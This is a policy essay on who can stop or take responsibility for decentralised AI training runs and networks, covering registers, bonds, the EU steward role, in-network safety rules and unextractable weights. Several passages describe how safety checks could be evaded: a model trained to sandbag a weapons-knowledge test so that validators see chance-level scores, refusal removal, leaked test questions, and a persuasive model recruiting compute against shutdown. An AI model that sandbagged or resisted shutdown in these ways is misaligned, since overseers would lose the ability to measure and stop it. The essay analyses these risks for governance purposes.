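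No host can choose the pretraining data, because training has finished by the time it gets the model. A cloud company could sometimes interrupt training if contributors rent their chips from it, as some of Covenant-72B's probably did. But cutting off one company's customers would have removed only some of the contributors, and others could have replaced them. The company would also need to know that its customers were training a dangerous model, and it could normally see only a group of busy chips exchanging data.

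Private use is the largest gap. A criminal with a suitable workstation can remove an open-weight model's refusals and run it without a filter, a log or an account that anyone can close. Strict rules for hosts could push more people towards private copies, including people who only want to keep their medical questions to themselves.

### Sharing the work of running a model

People who can't afford enough hardware to run a large model alone might also use decentralised inference, splitting the model between their machines much as Pluralis-8B's contributors did during training. If the network had no central operator, no single company could filter every request or cut off a user. Depending on the design, some participants might see only intermediate numbers instead of readable text.

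Network delays make it hard to run an ordinary language model across separate machines, because the model writes one text token at a time and each token requires a trip through all the machines. If one trip takes 0.15 seconds, a 400-token answer spends a minute in transit. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, describe a different kind of model that produces a whole passage in one trip. They served a model with the dimensions of a 75.8-billion-weight system across three machines connected by the public internet.

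That test measured whether the machines could run a model that large, not the quality of its answers. The text models they had actually trained were much smaller, and the three machines used data-centre chips. Their system is therefore very different from a frontier model running on strangers' home computers.

Serving millions of people would probably cost more on a shared network than in a data centre. Authorities could also pressure the owners of the network's largest machines or whoever maintained its software. But a user who wanted only a few dangerous answers could tolerate a slow network, and wouldn't need one if a model small enough to run on a single workstation could provide them.

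## Could someone be required, or a network be designed, to take responsibility?

Governments could require every very large shared training run to have a named coordinator, but they would need cloud companies and other businesses to enforce the rule against people who ignored it. Designers could instead write safety checks into a network's software, but someone would still have to choose and update the checks, and contributors would have a financial reason to get around them. The organisers of Covenant-72B, Pluralis-8B and Teutonic-I reported no such checks.

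### A name on a register

A law could forbid anyone to start or join a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP until a coordinator had registered. It would not have applied to any shared run so far, since Covenant-72B used only about a twentieth of that compute. A useful register would record what control the coordinator has over the run, as well as their name. Pluralis Research could expel contributors and end its run, so an order to stop would have worked. A lawyer who signed the form on a network's behalf might be unable to do either.

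Officials can't prevent strangers from running a program, so the law would have to work through companies. Repositories and inference hosts could refuse a model from an unregistered run, and exchanges could refuse to trade that run's network token. Checking a register is much easier than testing a model for dangerous abilities. Cloud companies could help less, because they often don't know which run a customer has joined. None of this would stop a group that owned its chips and kept the model to itself.

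The law could also require the coordinator to be a company, a foundation or an association that limits its members' liability. Courts would then know where to serve a lawsuit. But a shell company would satisfy that rule, and it could not pay victims or stop anything.

### Posting a bond

A bond is money that the organisers hand to a third party before the run and lose if the model causes a specified kind of harm. It works even if nobody can find them, because the third party already holds the money.

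The two founders could halve a 2% chance of a €10 million accident by running a test that costs them €15,000 of their time. If they had to post a bond that they would lose in an accident, the test would save them 1% of the bond on average, so a bond above €1.5 million would give them a reason to run it. That is small compared with the roughly $28 million that a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost in chips.

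The calculation assumes that somebody can always trace the harm to the model, and that the founders put up the money themselves. If they collected it from contributors, they would lose nothing by skipping the test. The bond would also have to be in ordinary currency, since a network token could lose its value on news of the accident. Deciding when to return the founders' money is hard, because an open-weight model stays in circulation indefinitely. A €1.5 million bond would cover only 15% of the damage from this accident, while a bond large enough to cover all of it would exclude most universities and volunteer groups.

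### The steward in European software law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, already has a role for organisations that look after software without selling it. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, who markets a product under their own name. Many open-source projects have no manufacturer, so the Act creates a lighter role, the "open-source software steward". A steward must:

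- be a legal person, such as a foundation or a company, rather than an individual volunteer
- not be the product's manufacturer
- aim to give sustained, systematic support to the development of particular open-source products that are meant for commercial use
- ensure that those products remain viable.

Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, describes stewards as organisations that support open-source projects without directly commercialising them. Their duties are much lighter than a manufacturer's:

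| | Manufacturer | Steward |
|---|---|---|
| Security work | Assess the risks and meet the Act's security requirements | Adopt a policy that encourages secure development and the repair of flaws |
| A flaw that attackers are exploiting | Report it | Report it, to the extent that the steward is involved in development |
| A severe security incident | Report it and tell affected users | The same, but only if it affects systems the steward provides for development |
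| A regulator's request | Prove compliance and cooperate | Hand over the policy and cooperate |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |
| Start of reporting | 11 September 2026 | 11 December 2027 |

The later reporting date for stewards comes from the *Frequently Asked Questions* of ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that runs the reporting platform. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The article on stewards applies the duty to report to them but doesn't repeat those deadlines. Stewards can't be fined, but the *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist* from OpenSSF, an industry group that works on open-source security, points out that authorities must order a steward who breaks the rules to put things right.

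A foundation that looked after an open-weight model would resemble a steward in some ways. It might host the files, publish corrections and answer questions, as the Psyche Foundation could for Consilience. But the Act defines software as computer code, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s obligations* (2026). Weights are numbers, so they may not qualify. The Act's definition of open-source software also requires openly shared source code. A project that published its training code under an open licence would fit that definition better than Teutonic-I, whose contributors kept their code private.

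The larger problem is that the Act deals with cybersecurity. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A chatbot that gives good advice on growing a pathogen may have no such weakness, so its steward would have nothing to report. If lawmakers copied the steward's role into the AI Act, they would have to give it different duties, such as publishing test results, receiving reports of harm and warning the companies that run the model.

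They could also usefully copy the rule that a manufacturer that is closing down and can no longer comply must tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes. An importer or distributor who discovers that a manufacturer has closed must also report it. A similar rule for training runs would require a coordinator that quit, as Covenant AI did when it left Bittensor, to tell regulators who was taking over.

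### When nobody volunteers

OpenSSF's *OSS and the CRA* (2025) says that only some projects are expected to have a steward and that programmers don't become stewards by default. An organisation can take on a steward's duties by supporting a project in the way the Act describes, but nobody has to provide that support. The European Commission says the Act doesn't apply to people who contribute code to open-source projects they aren't responsible for.

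When open-source software has no steward, the Act relies on businesses. A manufacturer that builds the software into a product must check it with due care. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer, at least for the part they changed. The Commission can also set up voluntary programmes in which users or other outsiders assess open-source software. Under a similar programme, a public laboratory could vouch for a model that nobody else looked after. If no business used the model and no organisation supported it, nobody would have these duties.

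Lawmakers could close that gap by naming a default coordinator. The obvious choice is whoever started the run, whom California's law arguably already covers. The founder would remain responsible until a capable successor registered, which would give them a strong reason to find one before leaving. This seems fair if the founder launched a frontier-scale run, but much harsher if they published a small experiment that strangers later made a thousand times larger. A threshold could separate these cases only if it were based on the computing power the founder had planned to use.

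A government could also pay a public laboratory to act as the model's caretaker by testing it, publishing a corrected version and warning companies that run it.

### Safety rules inside the network

Instead of looking for a responsible person, designers could make safety a condition of payment or release:

| Rule | Who would write it | Who could change it | How people could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
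| Validators score safety tests as well as predictions | The protocol's author, with experts to write the questions | Whoever can update the validators' software | Train the model on the questions, or train it to hide what it knows |
| A vote or waiting period comes before release | The protocol's author | Usually the voters themselves | Buy votes, or leak a copy |
| A fund pays outside evaluators | The organisers | Whoever controls the fund | Hire a lenient evaluator, or submit a tamer version of the model |
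| Keyholders can stop the run | The protocol's author, who also picks the first keyholders | The keyholders, or a majority of participants | Carry on elsewhere with the same code and weights |

The scoring rule is the easiest to picture, because Covenant-72B's validator already measured how much each contribution improved the model's predictions. A designer could subtract a penalty:

reward = improvement − λ × increase in danger

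Here danger is the share of questions the model gets right on a test of weapons knowledge, and λ is the weight the designer gives it. Suppose an update improves the prediction score by 0.002 and raises the danger score by 0.001. The contributor earns 0.001 if λ = 1 but loses 0.001 if λ = 3. Whoever sets λ therefore decides how much danger is acceptable in exchange for a better model.

Contributors could cheat by training the model to answer badly. On a test with four choices per question, a model without the relevant knowledge scores about 25%. A model with that knowledge can be trained to choose enough wrong answers to get the same score, and a validator that checks only the score can't tell the two apart. Retraining a copy might reveal the hidden knowledge, but that takes far more computing power than marking a test. If the network rewarded refusals instead, a model that refused everything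 would get full marks.

Questions would not stay secret for long in an open network. Covenant-72B's training took about 3,700 rounds. If validators saw 100 new questions in each round, they would see all of a bank of 10,000 within 100 rounds, less than 3% of the run. A trusted laboratory could keep the questions and mark the answers itself. The network would then depend on a known institution that regulators could question.

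A vote before release creates a conflict of interest, because the voters get paid when people use the model. Giving a veto to people with no stake would help, though someone has to appoint them. A waiting period works only if nobody can release the model early, and in a run like Covenant-72B every contributor could. If each of 70 contributors has an independent 1% chance of leaking it during the wait, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%.

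An evaluation fund looks more practical. Setting aside 1% of a $28 million training run would provide $280,000 for testing. To stop contributors from shopping for a friendly evaluator, the organisers could pick one at random from a list and pay it regardless of the result. But the fund would only pay for a report, so a separate rule would have to settle what happens if the results are bad.

A stop procedure could require, say, five of nine keyholders to agree. If their names were public, a court could order them to act, and the network would in effect have appointed coordinators. If they were anonymous, no court could reach them, and other participants couldn't tell whether one person held five of the keys.

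If a few people can change the software, as three signers can on Bittensor, they can remove any of the four rules. If nobody can change it, nobody can update the rules when researchers discover a new danger or a better test. Because the code is usually public, contributors who dislike a safety rule can also start a rival network without it.

### Long's case for a network without an owner

Long argued in 2024 that a network of this kind, which he called Protocol Learning, would reduce the danger from frontier AI even though nobody could switch it off. He reasoned that companies cut corners on safety because each fears its rivals will get ahead. If a shared network could gather more computing power than any company, they would gain more by joining it than by racing. Countries that can't afford their own frontier model could contribute chips and get a say in the design of a shared one. Public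 data and code would also let outsiders look for harmful behaviour that somebody had planted or overlooked.

The argument about racing depends on a network outgrowing the companies, and the shared runs so far are thousands of times too small for that. Networks could also race one another. *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (Long, 2024) describes contributors choosing between runs much as investors choose between companies, by backing the model they expect to earn the most. A run that paused for six months of safety testing could lose its contributors to one that didn't.

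Public code is an advantage, but Long overstated it when he wrote that knowing the data and methods would eliminate the risk of planted behaviour. Outsiders can read the rules of a permissionless run without knowing whether contributors followed them. Teutonic-I's rules were public, for example, but nobody can list the text its contributors used.

Long acknowledged the No-Off Problem and worried most about a model persuasive enough to recruit people, who would then bring it more computing power. Stopping it would require existing participants to give up their income and newcomers to turn down the chance to replace them. Kryś and colleagues reviewed the problem in 2025 and found no clear solution.

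He did identify one emergency brake, which depends on how the network checks contributors' work. Since checking every calculation is expensive, a network could require a deposit, check a few contributions at random and destroy the deposit of anyone caught submitting false work. Suppose the network pays $10 per contribution and checks 5% of them. A cheat gains $10 in 95% of cases and loses the deposit in the rest, so cheating loses money on average once the deposit exceeds $190 (0.95 × $10 / 0.05).

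Someone could sabotage a dangerous training run by submitting false contributions and accepting the loss of some deposits. With deposits of $400, a government that submitted 100,000 false contributions would lose about $2 million and collect about $950,000 in payments for those that went undetected. Most governments could afford the difference. But nobody knows how many false contributions it would take to ruin a large model, and a competitor or a blackmailer could use the same method. As Long noted, this method would stop working if a network could check all work cheaply and almost perfectly. Sabotage of this kind also works only during training. Once the model was finished, authorities might have to cut communication lines.

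Contributors lose their deposits for faulty arithmetic but not for unsafe results, so one who correctly trained the model on instructions for a weapon would get the deposit back.

### Weights that nobody can take away

Long's plan also requires that no participant be able to collect all the weights, since a private copy would undercut the owners' income. Splitting the model between machines isn't enough, because an attacker could keep rejoining under new names and copy one part each time until they had them all.

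Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, proposed changing the parts continually so that pieces from different times don't fit together. With ordinary numbers in place of the large tables in a real model, it works like this:

1. One machine holds the number 6 and its neighbour holds 2. The model needs only their product, 12.
2. The machines pick a random number, 3. The first multiplies its number by 3 to get 18, and the second divides by 3 to get 2/3. The product is still 12.
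3. They forget the 3. Half a minute later they repeat the step with 5, which gives 90 and 2/15. The product is still 12.
4. An attacker who copied 18 earlier and copies 2/15 now gets 2.4, which is useless.

In a real model, a matrix T with thousands of rows replaces the random number. The first machine's weights V become VT and the next machine's weights U become T⁻¹U, so the product is unchanged, since VT × T⁻¹U = VU. New participants must wait two steps before they get a part, so nobody can leave and return quickly enough to match two parts.

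The team tested this on existing models with about 0.5 and 1 billion weights. After 10,000 changes at full precision, the models predicted text practically as well as before. One change every 30 seconds added about 3% to the larger model's response time. The team then joined mismatched pieces and tried to repair the model with further training, which took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train it from scratch.

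This is good evidence that the idea works in principle, but all the experiments were simulations on a single machine, and they didn't cover attacks that infer secrets from the timing of calculations. A saving of up to 40% might also tempt a government that wanted a frontier model. The method also doesn't prevent a customer from buying millions of answers and training an imitation model on them.

It also relies on no attacker controlling too many machines. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of a successful theft as roughly

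(T − 2) × (3pR)^S

where T is now the number of time steps, p the attacker's share of the machines, R the number of copies of each part and S the number of parts. In a network of 1,000 machines with 50 parts and 20 copies of each, an attacker with five machines has practically no chance, even after a million steps. With 17 machines, 3pR is 1.02, and the estimate no longer rules out a theft. The network could confine each owner to one part, but only if it could recognise an owner who used several names. Nobody managed to count the separate owners in the Covenant-72B run.

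### Control over use, but no view inside

If the weights really were impossible to extract, every request would have to pass through the network, which could filter requests as a company can.

It is less clear that the participants would want to. Users would pay with single-use credentials that anyone can buy and resell, so banning a user would achieve little unless every seller checked identities. Long has also repeatedly promised guaranteed access, and said in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) that his goal was an "uncensored" competitor to the large companies. A network can't guarantee access to everyone and also turn away people who want help with a weapon.

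Outsiders would find the model harder to test than an open-weight one. They could ask it questions, as any customer can, but they couldn't examine its internal calculations or retrain a copy to test for misuse. The retraining test would matter less if hostile users couldn't get a copy either. If someone stole the weights, however, the test would matter a great deal, and nobody would have run it before the theft.

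*A Third Path* (Long, 2025) claimed that its approach would make models far easier to audit than publishing the final weights does. A year later, Long and his co-authors conceded that unextractable weights prevent safety evaluations and could help people host harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggested that a diverse group of participants monitor the model together and publish a log of its behaviour. This would be useful, but the monitors would earn money from the model. The network could admit an independent laboratory and let it run retraining experiments on the participants' machines, although a majority could presumably vote to shut it out.

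### Less concentrated power

The broader case for decentralised AI starts from distrust of the companies that would otherwise control it. Long gives the example of a student who asks an AI tutor whether oligopolies are bad. If a handful of companies make all the tutors, the answer comes from a product of an oligopoly. Long also doubts that falling prices will protect anyone, because Standard Oil cut the price of kerosene from 26 cents a gallon to 5 while it built a monopoly.

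Kryś and colleagues add that much useful data, such as recordings from cars and security cameras, belongs to people who don't want to hand it to an AI company. Shared training could use this data where it is stored, which would also help countries that forbid its export.

Recent events have strengthened the argument about access. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, customers had to wait until July. A network spread across 30 countries could have kept running. People who depend on AI for their work have good reason to value that, particularly if they live outside the United States.

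The same event is the best argument for having someone who can be compelled to act. An official with evidence that a model was helping terrorists could reach Anthropic in an afternoon, whereas a network might need days to hold a vote. A person can also respond to situations the rules don't cover, explain a decision to a court and be punished for lying about it. The software that runs a network can do none of these things, and each participant in the network can truthfully say they lacked the power to act.

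Supporters of decentralisation would reply, correctly, that whoever can compel a company to stop a dangerous model can also compel it to censor a harmless one. That is a reason to limit what officials can order and to let courts review those orders, but it doesn't follow that nobody should be able to stop a model. A majority of token holders can also abuse its power, and people harmed by its decisions have no court of appeal inside the network.

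Projects can get most of the benefits and still have a responsible party. Project Tapestry's members plan to keep their data local and also set up a legal entity. About 1,000 researchers at 250 institutions created BLOOM, an open language model, and trained it for 117 days at a cost of around €3 million. Long objects that such projects need grant-makers' approval, which is a fair complaint about who gets to innovate but not about safety. The Decentralization Research Center found that the alternatives to concentrated AI don't depend on matching the frontier, and that most of them fall outside the safety debate about a few frontier systems. A hospital network that trains a small model on its own records can have a great deal of independence and still have a manager who can be reached.

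Guaranteed access to a frontier model is the exception, since preventing governments from withdrawing the model also prevents them from stopping it. As a compromise, a network could give a named panel only the power to pause the model for 14 days. The panel couldn't read users' data, alter the model or extend the pause without a court's approval. Users would lose access for two weeks at most if the panel made a mistake, and a regulator would have a contact. But a pause would achieve little if participants could copy the weights, and Long and colleagues have so far protected only small models in a simulation.
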